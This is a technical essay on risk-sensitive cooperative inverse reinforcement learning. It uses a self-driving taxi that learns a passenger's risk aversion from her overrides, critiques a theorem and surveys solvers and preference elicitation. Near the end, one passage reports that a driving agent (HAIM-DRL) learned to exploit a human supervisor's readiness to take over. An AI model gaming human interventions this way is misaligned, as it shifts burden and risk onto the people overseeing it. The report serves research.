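| 90 percent quantile | 34 | 36 | Risky |
| Average of the worst-served fifth | 42 | 38 | Steady |
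| Worst case | 50 | 40 | Steady |

A car that uses the average score plans as if for a single passenger with the average θ, here 0.014, because the score is linear in θ. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which studies robots that are unsure of their designer's true aims, makes the general point that averaging over candidate rewards is equivalent to planning with their mean, so the uncertainty itself has no effect. In the taxi example, a car that plans this way takes the risky road only if more than five in six passengers are bold.

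The quantile car looks for the lowest score that at least 90 percent of passengers would match or beat. Capponi and colleagues offer this as a way to serve a chosen share of types well. The remaining passengers' scores don't count. If the cautious passenger's θ were 5 instead of 0.05, the risky road would score 2,030 for her, but the entry in the table would still be 34. The quantile (called value at risk in finance) also violates the convexity axiom in general, so it doesn't strictly fit the paper's definition of the game. The measure in the third row, CVaR applied to types instead of outcomes, does.

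#### The worst case is always the most risk-averse type

The worst-case car uses the prior only to determine which types have a probability above zero, and it always plans for the one with the highest θ. Variance can't be negative, so for any given trip, E[C] + θ · Var[C] rises with θ, or stays level if the variance is zero. The passenger with the highest θ therefore has the highest score. This also holds when passengers can override the car. Each type then picks the option with the lowest score for her, and because no option's score falls as θ rises, the lowest score doesn't fall either.

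A worst-case car is thus an ordinary car with θ fixed at the highest candidate value. If the manufacturer adds a new highest value of 0.2 and gives it a probability of one in a million, every car in the fleet starts to plan for a passenger with that value. Learning would help only if it ruled that value out entirely. A car that recalculated the worst case at every junction would keep planning for 0.2 while that value had any probability, and no override reduces the probability to exactly zero if people sometimes press the wrong button.

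### Whether the scores of different types are comparable

All of these measures compare one passenger's score of 36 minutes with another's 40. Each score is equivalent to a guaranteed trip of that length, but the comparison also assumes that a guaranteed 40-minute trip is equally bad for everyone, which passengers' choices cannot confirm.

Suppose the bold passenger is in a hurry and every minute matters twice as much to her. Doubling her scores gives 68 for the risky road and 72 for the steady one. She still prefers the risky road by the same proportion, and if the override cost is doubled too, all her choices between trips stay the same. But the worst case is now 68 on the risky road and 72 on the steady one, so the worst-case car switches to the risky road. The most risk-averse type is no longer the worst off. This issue doesn't show up in the usual formula, which gives every type's mean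 a weight of one.

*Inverse Reward Design* tested a robot whose designer had forgotten to account for lava. The robot kept a set of reward functions that could each explain the designer's instructions, and took the path with the highest worst-case reward across the set. It mostly avoided the lava, although the same caution would make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. According to an appendix to the paper, such a plan also depends on where each candidate reward function has its zero, which is usually arbitrary.

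The same thing happens at the fork, where the car's choice depends on which road it uses as the baseline, even though neither type's preferences change. If the car measures each type's score relative to the steady road, the risky road scores −2 for the bold passenger and +10 for the cautious one, and the steady road scores 0 for both. The worst (highest) scores are 10 for the risky road and 0 for the steady one, so the car takes the steady road. If it measures relative to the risky road, the steady road scores +2 for the bold passenger and −10 for the cautious one, and the risky road scores 0 for both. The worst scores are then 2 for the steady road and 0 for the risky one, so the car takes the risky road.

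One reasonable reference point is the best outcome each type could have had. The cautious passenger then loses 10 on the risky road and the bold one loses 2 on the steady road, which favours the steady road. *Inverse Reward Design* compared several reference points for its robot and got the best results from the average features of the environment the designer had in mind, but it predicts that the right choice will vary by situation. Averaging over types is less sensitive to the reference point, because moving a type's zero changes all options by the same amount. The average still depends on how heavily each type's minutes are weighted.

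### What counts as a solution

Capponi and colleagues call their solution a risk-sensitive Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for the passenger, a strategy for the car and a rule for the car's beliefs, and it has to meet these conditions:

- Given the car's strategy, no other strategy would give the passenger a lower score ρ_θ(C), whatever her θ.
- Given what each type of passenger does, no other strategy would give the car a lower value of ρᴹ(ρ_θ(C)).
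- The beliefs start at the prior and follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

The last condition doesn't determine the car's belief after an event to which the car had assigned zero probability. If the car expects every type to stay silent and the passenger overrides anyway, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero, so the definition allows any belief.

In an ordinary Bayesian equilibrium, each player maximises an expected utility. The new definition replaces the expectations with risk measures. It compares whole strategies at departure, so it doesn't require the passenger to want to continue with her strategy halfway through the trip. With mean-variance scores she may not want to, because of the time inconsistency described earlier. Capponi and colleagues list the stronger requirement, subgame perfection, as future work.

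### The coordinator

To find an equilibrium, Capponi and colleagues borrow a construction from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), which deals with teams whose members share some information and keep the rest to themselves. An imaginary coordinator sees only the information that all members share. It gives each member a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the member might privately know. The coordinator can't choose the action directly because it doesn't know the member's private information.

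Nayyar and colleagues illustrate this with two controllers that each make a yes-or-no decision. Both see one shared yes-or-no observation, and each also sees a private one. A strategy gives a decision for each of the four combinations of observations, so each controller has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, and together they have 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. The coordinator looks at the shared observation first, then chooses a rule for each controller that maps its private observation to a decision. Each controller has four such rules, which gives 16 pairs for each of the two shared values, or 32 cases to check instead of 256.

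In the taxi, θ is the only private information. The coordinator chooses the car's action and a rule for the passenger, such as "override if bold, stay silent if cautious". It then sees what the passenger did and updates its belief about θ. It minimises the car's own objective, ρᴹ(ρ_θ(C)), over both players' strategies together.

Here is the full calculation for one fork, with overrides allowed at q = 1 and a car that averages over types. Let p be the probability that the passenger is bold. If the car defaults to the steady road, the bold passenger should override and the cautious one should stay silent, and the average is 35p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 5p. If the car defaults to the risky road, the roles reverse and the average is 34p + 41(1 − p) = 41 − 7p. The coordinator takes the lower of the two:

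V(p) = min( 40 − 5p, 41 − 7p )

The lines cross at p = 1/2. With overrides, the average car takes the risky road when more than half of passengers are bold, rather than more than five in six, because any passenger given the wrong default now loses only the minute it takes to correct it.

A pair of strategies can be an equilibrium without being the coordinator's choice. Suppose 40 percent of passengers are bold, the car defaults to the risky road and cautious passengers override. The average is 38.2. If the car alone switched to the steady road, cautious passengers would still send their signal and pay for it, bold passengers would get 36, and the average would rise to 39. Neither player can improve matters alone, yet the other arrangement, with a steady default and bold passengers overriding, has an average of 38. Nayyar and colleagues call solutions like the first person-by-person optimal.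 (The example relies on the formal rule that she acts without seeing the car's choice in that period. If she could wait to see which way the car was turning, cautious passengers would save their signal, bold ones would send theirs, and the car would gain by switching.)

### Theorem 1 and where its proof fails

In Theorem 1, Capponi and colleagues prove that any solution to the coordinator's problem is a risk-sensitive Bayesian equilibrium. They do this by checking the three conditions.

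The car's condition holds because the coordinator shares the car's objective. If the car could do better by changing only its own strategy, the coordinator would already have made that change. The condition on beliefs holds because the coordinator updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the strategies it has prescribed.

The passenger's condition is harder to prove, because she minimises her own score and not the coordinator's objective. If one type of passenger could lower her score with a different strategy, the coordinator could put that strategy into the plan for that type and change nothing else. Her score would fall and the other types' scores would stay the same. The proof then uses monotonicity to conclude that the coordinator's objective would also fall, which contradicts the assumption that the plan was optimal.

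The last step does not follow, because the paper defines monotonicity to mean only that ρᴹ cannot rise when some scores fall. If ρᴹ stays the same, there is no contradiction.

That is what happens with a worst-case car at the fork. Let the car default to the steady road, and consider two plans for the passenger:

| Plan | Bold passenger | Cautious passenger | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody overrides | 36 | 40 | 40 |
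| The bold passenger overrides | 35 | 40 | 40 |

No plan can do better than 40, since the cautious passenger can't get below 40 even from a car that knows her type. Both plans therefore solve the coordinator's problem. But the first is not an equilibrium, so Theorem 1 is false as stated. Under that plan, a bold passenger is supposed to stay silent but would rather override and get 35 instead of 36.

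The counterexample does not depend on the mean-variance score's violation of monotonicity. The argument uses only the monotonicity of the car's measure, and the worst case satisfies all three axioms. The counterexample also holds if the passenger uses entropic risk, which satisfies them too. With β = 0.02 for the bold passenger and 0.1 for the cautious one, the bold passenger gets 36.0 by staying silent and 34.9 by overriding, and the worst case remains 39.3 either way.

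The repair is to require that ρᴹ fall whenever a type with positive prior probability does better and no type does worse. The average meets this condition, since saving a bold passenger one minute lowers it by p. The worst case, quantiles and CVaR all fail it, because they don't change when passengers who are already well served do better. A manufacturer that wanted a cautious car could meet the condition by mixing the worst case with a small share of the average.

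A weaker repair keeps the worst case but claims only that at least one of the coordinator's solutions is an equilibrium. Replacing each type's strategy in any solution with her best response to the car can't raise the objective, so the new plan is still a solution, and it is also an equilibrium. A program has to break ties in the passengers' favour to find such a solution.

The car's strategy depends on its belief, which depends on what it expects each type to do. If the coordinator swaps in a new strategy for one type, the car interprets the passenger's actions differently and may drive differently, whereas if a passenger deviates on her own, the car keeps its old interpretation. The proof holds if the car's strategy depends directly on the history of junctions and actions, because its response to each history then stays the same after the swap.

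Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use a simpler argument for games in which both players have the same payoff. If one player deviates from an optimal pair of strategies, the result is another pair with the same objective, so it can't do better. The argument doesn't apply to a worst-case car because its objective differs from the passenger's.

### Solving the coordinator's problem

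Capponi and colleagues solve the coordinator's POMDP by backward induction, the recursion over beliefs described earlier. At each junction and belief, the program now chooses an action for the car together with a rule for the passenger. One such step produces the function V(p) above.

The reduction makes the problem much easier to solve than the general problem of two agents with separate information. The general problem is NEXP-complete, which is harder than NP-complete, because each agent has to reason about everything the other might have seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the cooperative game avoids this, since the human's knowledge of θ is the only private information. The number of hidden states is the number of visible states times the number of types, so a map with eight junctions and two types has 16.

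The coordinator's list of actions is a bigger problem. The car has five actions. The passenger has six, and the coordinator must specify one of them for every type, so with K types there are

5 × 6ᴷ

combinations to consider at each junction and belief. That is 180 for two types, 1,080 for three and about 302 million for ten. A finer list of candidate values makes the model more realistic and quickly makes it unsolvable by this method.

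#### An update without the exponential factor

Most of those combinations are pointless, because they prescribe actions the passenger would never choose. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a way to skip them. Backward induction works out the later parts of a plan first, so when the program reaches a given junction, it has already computed what the car will do after each possible action by the passenger. Since she knows θ, the program can calculate the best action for each type directly, without trying the others.

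Written with costs instead of rewards, the update for one plan of the car and one type of passenger is

α(s, θ) = min over aᴴ of [ c(s, aᴴ, aᴹ) + Σ P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴹ) · α′(s′, θ) ]

where aᴹ is the car's planned action and α′ is the expected cost of the plan that the car will follow after seeing aᴴ. The minimum is inside the formula for each type, so finding K best responses takes K short searches instead of one search through 6ᴷ combinations. The coordinator's choice shrinks to the car's five actions. Malik and colleagues proved that the result is still optimal and that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of 6ᴷ in the taxi's terms.

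They tested the new method against the ordinary one on a cooking game in which only the human knows the recipe. With two ingredients and two recipes, the ordinary method took 4.4 seconds and the new one took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 395 and 0.11 seconds. With four or more, the ordinary method exceeded 16 gigabytes of memory, while the new one took 0.3 seconds for six. The number of actions limited the new method more than the number of types, which here are the recipes. Adding a third ingredient raised the new method's time to five seconds, and the ordinary method hadn't finished after two hours.

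The update also works for people who make mistakes. The program can use any rule that turns the values of a person's actions into probabilities, instead of assuming that each type picks her best action. This matters because the solutions are hard for a person to follow. In one of them, a person who wants a sandwich does nothing at first, and the robot has to infer that she doesn't want soup, since she would then have reached for the tomatoes. In simulations with four recipes, the pair made the right dish more than 90 percent of the time when the human behaved this way. When the simulated human acted as if the robot weren't learning from her, the figure was about 70 percent, or 40 percent if she also made mistakes.

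Malik and colleagues prove their results for expected rewards. Their method requires each type's total cost to split into the cost of the current step and the cost of the remaining steps. Mean-variance scores split this way when segment costs are independent and neither player reacts to the cost so far, as in the taxi example. The program can then treat each segment's mean plus θ times its variance as an ordinary cost that depends on θ. If the car averages over types, the risk-sensitive game becomes a risk-neutral one with these costs, and the faster update applies.

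#### Newer solvers

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while it is working, even with the improved update. Their own method is much faster but covers fewer games, those in which one action by the human can reveal her goal without any loss to her. The method first works out how a robot would respond to a human who ignored it, then how a human would act if she anticipated that response, and finally how a robot should interpret such a human. They proved that one round of this is enough. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of types times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. For the taxi, that product would be 90 with three types and 300 with ten.

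In one example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape allows only one sensible next move, and the second allows that move and one other. Suppose the robot assumes that the human ignores it and gives the first shape an initial probability of b. Seeing the shared move can raise this probability to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is below a third, the probability stays below a half, so when the human wants the first shape, the robot finishes the wrong one whatever she does. After a round of mutual reasoning, each move indicates a different shape and the problem disappears, provided that the human chooses almost perfectly.

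The taxi with a positive q is outside this class. A bold passenger who faces a steady default can reveal her type only by incurring the override penalty, so she gets 35, whereas a car that already knew her type would have given her 34.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took on a game that no exact method could solve. An assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plans, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. To make this feasible, they solved only for the assistant's behaviour. They first trained a model of how people build, partly on recordings of five people, and held it fixed. The human then becomes part of the environment, which leaves a POMDP for the assistant alone. A neural network predicts the house and the human's next action, and a tree search uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

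A standard learning algorithm built at most 7 percent of the house, even after adjustments. The new assistant built about 26 percent and cut the simulated human's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. This seems the more practical approach for a taxi company with many recorded trips, but it optimises an average. Its solution also isn't an equilibrium, because the human model doesn't adjust to the assistant the way a passenger would adjust to her car.

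### When the junction and the belief are not enough

Backward induction also requires the Markov property, which can fail when traffic is correlated over time. Capponi and colleagues concede that treating the risks of different hours as separate would then be wrong, and that without this separation the coordinator's problem "no longer satisfies the Markov property".

The error can be large. Suppose a route has two segments, each with a variance of 100. If they are independent, the total variance is 200 and the cautious passenger's penalty is 0.05 × 200 = 10 minutes. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the total variance is 300 and the penalty is 15 minutes. The 5-minute difference is as large as the gap in mean cost between the two roads in the running example.

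Correlated traffic is easier to handle than the variance. If the car adds the current level of traffic to its state, the next segment's cost may again depend only on the current state. Handling the variance generally requires tracking the accumulated cost, even when traffic is independent. Each addition multiplies the number of states, and the coordinator has 5 × 6ᴷ actions to consider in each state.

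This affects the claim that existing methods can solve the coordinator's problem. In the static example by Nayyar and colleagues, the coordinator could choose a rule for each of the two values of the shared observation separately, because an expected cost is a sum of one term for each value. A variance also depends on how far apart the average costs for the two values are, so the best rule for one value depends on the rule for the other. The idea of the coordinator and the repaired theorem are unaffected because they compare complete strategies, regardless of how those strategies are found.

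### Later work on risk and uncertain models

Several later papers present methods for planning cautiously when the decision-maker is unsure which model of the world is true. These methods usually replace variance with CVaR, and they differ in where they apply it.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the risk measure closest to the one the car applies over passenger types. It averages the outcomes within each candidate model and then applies CVaR across the models, weighted by the current belief. This penalises uncertainty about which model is correct but is neutral about the randomness within each model. In the taxi, it would correspond to a car that is risk-averse about misjudging its passenger, with a passenger who is risk-neutral about traffic.

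*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies a single CVaR to the total return and shows that this covers both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it. The paper rewrites the problem as a two-player game and solves it approximately with tree search. A single measure is simpler than the nested pair in the 2017 game, but it can't represent a bold passenger in a cautious company's car, because the same α sets the aversion to both kinds of risk.

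Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty*, apply CVaR to players' types in games. They describe the risk in Capponi and colleagues as inherent, meaning that it comes from chance, and present their own treatment of uncertainty about types as new. That description fits the 2017 paper's calculations, which all average over types, but not its definition of the game, which gives the car a risk measure over types. As expected, the 2022 paper's risk-sensitive algorithms did better on the risk-adjusted measure and worse on average in 100 random toy games. The size of the gains is hard to interpret because the reported averages for the worst cases are higher than the averages over all cases.

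Other work makes the recursion easier by applying the risk measure at every step. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CVaR with a belief over models. Its update brings any two estimates of future value closer together, so repeating it leads to a single answer. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adds the immediate cost to the CVaR of the values of the possible next beliefs, because this takes less computation than the CVaR of the total. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) applies the measure to the immediate cost instead.

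Applying CVaR at every step gives a different answer from applying it once to the total delay. Suppose two independent stretches of road each add 0 or 10 minutes with equal probability, and α is 0.5. The total delay is 20 minutes a quarter of the time and 10 minutes half the time, so the worst half of trips has an average delay of 15 minutes. Applied to each stretch separately, CVaR is 10 minutes per stretch, which adds up to 20, the worst possible outcome. On a longer trip, the gap would grow with every added stretch.

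## What an override or a silence tells the car

At each junction, the passenger either overrides the car or stays silent. Capponi and colleagues treat both as evidence about θ and update the car's belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(aᴴ | s, b, θ) / Σ b(θ̃) · P(aᴴ | s, b, θ̃)

Here b and b′ are the beliefs before and after her action, and P(aᴴ | s, b, θ) is the probability that a passenger of type θ would take action aᴴ at junction s. The car takes these probabilities from the coordinator's plan.

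In the two-route example, suppose the passenger is equally likely to be bold (θ = 0.01) or cautious (θ = 0.05), and the override cost q is one minute. If nobody intervenes, the car plans for the average θ of 0.03. The risky road then scores 42 and the steady one 38, so the car heads for the steady road. An override would improve the bold passenger's score from 36 to 35 but worsen the cautious passenger's from 40 to 51. In the ideal model, the bold passenger therefore always overrides and the cautious one never does, so an override raises the car's belief that the passenger is bold from 0.5 to 1, and silence lowers it to 0.

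The cautious passenger therefore reveals her type without doing anything. Capponi and colleagues describe the fork a little differently, with both types signaling which road they prefer and the signal fully revealing their type. But with equal priors, the cautious passenger doesn't need to signal. She would spend a minute to get the road the car was about to take anyway, and her silence would reveal her type just as clearly.

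Silence is evidence only where the types would behave differently. On the map in the 2017 paper, both types want the same directions until the third period, so silence before then leaves the car's belief at 0.5. The car would also learn nothing from silence if the override penalty q were above the two minutes that the risky road is worth to the bold passenger, because she would then stay silent too.

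### Passengers who make mistakes

Real passengers get distracted, misjudge the roads or decide that a minute isn't worth the bother. The noisy-choice model allows for this by making the better option more likely instead of certain. In its logistic form, the probability of an override is

P(override | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λG))

where G is the number of minutes the passenger would gain by overriding, after paying q. The sensitivity λ is per minute and sets how reliably she picks the better option.

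With λ = 1, the bold passenger, who gains one minute by overriding, does so 73 percent of the time. The cautious passenger, who would lose 11 minutes, overrides about once in 60,000 trips. After a silence, the probability that the passenger is bold is 0.27 / (0.27 + 1.00), or about 0.21. The table shows how much these results depend on λ.

| Sensitivity λ | Belief in bold after silence | Belief in bold after an override |
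|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.99998 |
| 5 | 0.007 | Almost 1 |

At λ = 1, an override is nearly conclusive and a silence is not, because the bold passenger has only a minute at stake. The calculation also assumes that the fork is the last one on the trip. If an identical fork lay ahead, overriding now would reveal her type to the car and spare her another override later. She would then gain two minutes, and silence would lower the car's probability that the passenger is bold to 0.11.

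The figure of 0.99998 looks too high because the logistic curve makes an 11-minute mistake almost impossible, even though a passenger can touch the wrong part of the screen. If one in 50 passengers of either type overrides by accident, the belief after an override is 0.97. The override is still strong evidence, but the car can now correct its belief if later evidence points the other way.

Some evidence suggests that people's interventions contain information about their preferences. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) studies a cruise-control function that plans its speed from map data and adjusts the plan when the driver presses a pedal. Because drivers tend to react late and overcorrect, the algorithm moves the start of each intervention earlier, by at most three seconds of driving, and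 averages the driver's speed with its own. In a simulator study with 43 regular users of driver assistance, satisfaction rose significantly and interventions became significantly less frequent.

That study concerns speed, not route choice, and its drivers were supervising the car, which a taxi passenger need not do. It also cites earlier findings that drivers intervene consistently at particular places but not at similar places elsewhere. If passengers behave the same way, an override at one fork may be better evidence about that fork than about the passenger's general attitude to risk.

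### What one fork can separate

The ideal update goes to 0 or 1 because there are only two candidate types. A choice between two roads shows only whether θ is above or below their switching point (about 0.017 in the running example).

The override cost makes the answer even less precise. If the car defaults to the steady road, the passenger gains from an override only if 5 − 300θ is more than the override cost of one minute, so θ must be below 0.0133. If the car defaults to the risky road, she gains only if θ is above 0.02. A passenger with θ between those values overrides neither default.

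The candidate values of θ in the 2017 simulation are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. At the running example's fork, a passenger with θ = 0.1 scores the risky road at 70 and the steady one at 45, while a passenger with θ = 0.2 scores them at 110 and 55. Both passengers clearly prefer the steady road, so nothing they are likely to do there helps the car tell them apart.

A different pair of roads would distinguish θ = 0.1 from θ = 0.2. Suppose the first has a mean of 30 and a variance of 100, and the second a mean of 39 and a variance of 40, so the switching point is θ = 9/60 = 0.15. A passenger with θ = 0.1 scores them at 40 and 43 and prefers the first, while a passenger with θ = 0.2 scores them at 50 and 47 and prefers the second. If the car starts with equal beliefs in these two types and defaults to the first road, then at λ = 1 an override raises its belief in θ = 0.2 to 0.98 and silence lowers it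 to 0.11.

At best, each choice between two roads halves the number of remaining candidates, so singling out one of ten values would take at least four error-free choices, at forks whose switching points fall in the right places. The car may not need to single out one value. If every fork ahead resembles the running example, the car would take the same route whether the coefficient is 0.1 or 0.2.

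A financial adviser can choose which situations to put to a client, and *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) proposes ways to design them so that the answers distinguish between candidate values of the risk-aversion coefficient faster. The paper also has a simpler way to tolerate mistakes, which is to reduce the weight on each candidate value according to how bad the person's choice would have been if that value were hers. At the taxi's fork, a bold passenger who stays silent loses one minute, and a cautious one loses nothing. With exponential weights and a learning rate of 1, the probability that the passenger is bold falls to e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + 1), or 0.27, which is close to the logistic model's 0.21. The paper proves that the weights eventually concentrate on the true value when the situations are random.

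### What a wrong guess costs

Capponi and colleagues measure a strategy by its regret, which is the strategy's average score minus the average score of a car that knows θ from the start. With equal priors, the informed car averages (34 + 40) / 2 = 37.

| Strategy | Bold passenger | Cautious passenger | Average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ignores risk, no overrides | 34 | 50 | 42 | 5 |
| Car plans for the average type, no overrides | 36 | 40 | 38 | 1 |
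| Both types signal their preferred road | 35 | 41 | 38 | 1 |
| Steady default, only the bold type signals | 35 | 40 | 37.5 | 0.5 |

If both types signal, passengers do no better on average than if neither type could signal. They do better when one type signals and the other stays silent.

Overrides also make a bad default much less harmful. If cautious passengers can override the car that ignores risk, their score improves from 50 to 41 and the car's regret drops from 5 to 0.5, which is as good as the best strategy in the table.

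#### How a cheap override changes the default

In the coordinator's calculation, with overrides at q = 1, the probability that the passenger is bold must exceed only 1/2, rather than 5/6, for the car to take the risky road. If 70 percent of passengers are bold, a car without overrides should take the steady road, with a regret of 1.4. With overrides, it should take the risky road and let the cautious 30 percent correct it, which reduces the regret to 0.3.

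The threshold is 1/2 for any positive q below two minutes, because both types will then correct a wrong default and each correction costs the same. Between two and ten minutes, only cautious passengers still find an override worthwhile. A steady default then costs each bold passenger two minutes and a risky default costs each cautious one q minutes, so the threshold is

p = q / (q + 2)

It rises from 1/2 at q = 2 to 5/6 at q = 10, where cautious passengers stop overriding too.

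This argument depends on passengers using the override. A cautious passenger who sleeps through a risky default loses ten minutes, while a bold one who sleeps through a steady default loses two. If one passenger in ten of each type never intervenes, the threshold at q = 1 rises from 0.50 to 0.63, and if one in five never does, it rises to 0.70. A manufacturer would want to know what share of people never intervene before relying on passengers to correct the car.

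### Steering towards informative forks

The choice of default also affects how much the car learns. With equal priors and q = 1, the steady and risky defaults have the same regret in the ideal model. They differ once passengers make mistakes. These are the figures for λ = 1:

| Default | Belief in bold after silence | Belief in bold after an override | Chance that the car's best guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
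| Steady | 0.21 | 0.99998 | 13 percent |
| Risky | 0.9999 | 0.05 | 2 percent |

The risky default gives better evidence because a cautious passenger gains nine minutes by overriding it and will almost always do so. This could be a reason to choose it if more forks lie ahead. But the car would be heading for a road the passenger may hate to see whether she objects.

Chen, Hsu and Lee studied this kind of probing in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), with another driver in place of the passenger. Their simulated car has to merge or cross in front of a driver who is either aggressive or conservative. If the car waits, the driver keeps a steady speed, so the car can't tell which type the driver is. If it starts to move over, a conservative driver slows down and an aggressive one may accelerate.

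To encourage such tests, their planner adds a bonus to each action's reward. The bonus is a constant, β, times the expected change in the belief, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. At the taxi's fork with λ = 1, the expected change is 0.73 for the steady default and 0.95 for the risky one. If β were one minute, the car would accept a reward up to about 0.2 minutes lower to get the better evidence from the risky default.

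Chen and colleagues built their simulated drivers from recordings of ten people, who each drove eight times aggressively and eight times conservatively. They ran 200 simulations of each scenario. When the car had enough room, probing got it to its goal significantly sooner, and fewer than 2 percent of runs had a near miss (two cars less than a second from colliding at their current speeds). Probing caused many near misses when the cars were close and moving fast. At the intersection, the rate exceeded the 35 percent that an older traffic study reported for ordinary driving.

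The researchers fixed most of this by shrinking the bonus for actions that a careful human driver had rarely taken in the same situation. A taxi company could similarly rule out tests that would be bad for a passenger who didn't respond.

#### When people do the car's work

A car that learns from corrections may also learn to provoke them. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) trained a driving agent with a human expert ready to take over. Without a penalty on takeovers, the agent tended to drive straight towards the edge of the road, having learned to exploit the expert's readiness to step in, and its success rate in testing was 2 percent. The 2017 model guards against this by including q in the trip cost that the car is designed to keep low, but this safeguard depends on an accurate estimate of q. If the attention and irritation of an override are equivalent to three minutes for a passenger and the car counts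 only one, she will have to override too often.

In the ideal model with two types and q = 1, the first informative fork reveals the passenger's type, and the total regret is half a minute at equal priors. A detour to a more informative fork is therefore worth at most half a minute of the passenger's time, however many forks follow. It could be worth more for a passenger who makes mistakes or seldom intervenes.

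### Asking outright

The same limit applies to a question at pickup. If everyone answers truthfully, the regret is just the time the question takes, so the question has to take less than 30 seconds with equal priors, and less than six seconds if 90 percent of passengers are bold. The case for asking is stronger if many passengers never override, because the car that plans for the average type then has a regret of one minute on every trip with such a fork, with no override to correct it.

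Deciding what to ask is harder. Few people could state their risk aversion as a coefficient per minute, and answers to indirect questions are unreliable. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence from finance, where automated advisers mostly rely on online questionnaires. In one experiment, people tolerated more risk in hypothetical choices than in real ones. In another, the same investors' scores on six standard questionnaires correlated only weakly. *A Robo-Advisor System* (2024), which asked 60 people to compare pairs of investments, also found that users sometimes contradicted themselves about risk.

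Alsabah and colleagues have the adviser ask for a decision instead. In each period, it either invests according to its current estimate of the investor's risk aversion or asks her to choose a portfolio herself, which takes her time. They assume this takes an hour a month and value that hour at 0.08 percent of an average account of $37,500. The investor makes mistakes, but her choices are right on average, so the adviser averages the coefficients implied by her choices.

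How often should it ask? To identify the right value with probability 1 − δ, the number of questions that the adviser needs is at most

1 + 4σ² / (δξ²)

where σ² is the variance of her mistakes and ξ is the gap between neighbouring candidate values. In the paper's simulation, the candidates run from 2.2 to 8.3 in steps of 0.1. An investor in the middle of that range can be off by up to 3 in either direction, which gives a variance of about 3.1. For 95 percent confidence, the bound is then about 24,800 questions.

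The simulated adviser asked only five times in each of three market conditions, and within two years its yearly results were very close to those of an adviser that knew the investor's risk aversion. The bound covers the worst case and is for finding the exact value on a fine grid, but an adviser whose estimate is slightly off will choose nearly the same portfolio. This is encouraging for taxis, where a whole range of θ leads to the same road. But an investor's answer gives more information than a passenger's. The simulated investor can put any share of her money into stocks, in steps of 0.01 percent, so each choice implies one coefficient. A passenger choosing between two roads shows only which side of the switching point her coefficient is on.

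Alsabah and colleagues suggest applying their method to self-driving taxis, where a rider chooses among several routes. A longer menu would help narrow the estimate of θ. If the taxi added a third road with a mean of 40 and a variance of 50, an error-free choice of the middle road would place θ between 0.017 and 0.1. They also point out that their algorithm is designed to reach good decisions quickly, with little regard for poor decisions made while it learns. That is acceptable for retirement savings, but they suggest designing for low regret when the horizon is shorter, and a taxi ride is very short.

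#### Asking too often

Asking more often doesn't always give a better estimate. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) models a client who reports her own risk aversion but exaggerates it after bad market returns and understates it after good ones. Her true risk aversion also changes now and then for personal reasons. If the adviser asks rarely, its estimate goes out of date. If it asks often, each answer is biased by only the latest returns, which have had less time to average out.

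The best interval depends on the sizes of the two effects. Suppose the market's volatility is 20 percent a year, the client has a 5 percent chance of a personal shift each month, and her bias is fairly strong (a coefficient of 4 in the model). Under the paper's approximate formula, the best interval is then four months, which gives an average error of about 12 percent, compared with about 18 percent if the adviser asks every month. If her true risk aversion never shifted, the adviser should not ask again.

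If a passenger's θ is fixed, this suggests that the taxi should ask her at a neutral moment and remember the answer. Just after a 40-minute jam, she may ask for the steady road more firmly than she would the next day.

#### Scores instead of choices

In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) propose that, instead of offering a menu, the adviser recommend one investment at a time and use the client's score for each to improve the next. They argue that a menu has only finitely many options, makes the client compare several things at once, and may leave her risk aversion unclear after a single noisy choice. In their model, a score is the probability that she would accept the recommendation. If her scores contain no errors and she also indicates whether each recommendation was too cautious or too aggressive, her responses identify her risk aversion exactly. If the scores are noisy, the probability of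 an acceptable recommendation still approaches one as the interaction continues.

A taxi could combine this idea with the noisy-choice model. Suppose a passenger indicates that she would take the risky road over the steady one seven times in ten. With λ = 1 and no override cost, the difference in scores must be ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 minutes. Setting 5 − 300θ = 0.85 gives θ ≈ 0.014, rather than only showing whether θ is above or below 0.017. The method needs the right λ, but an error matters little here, since λ = 2 would give 0.015.

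Scoring works only near the switching point, because passengers with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2 would both put their chance of taking the risky road at practically zero. It also still lacks experimental support, since Wang and Wong's results are theorems about a client who behaves as the model assumes.

### The 2017 simulation

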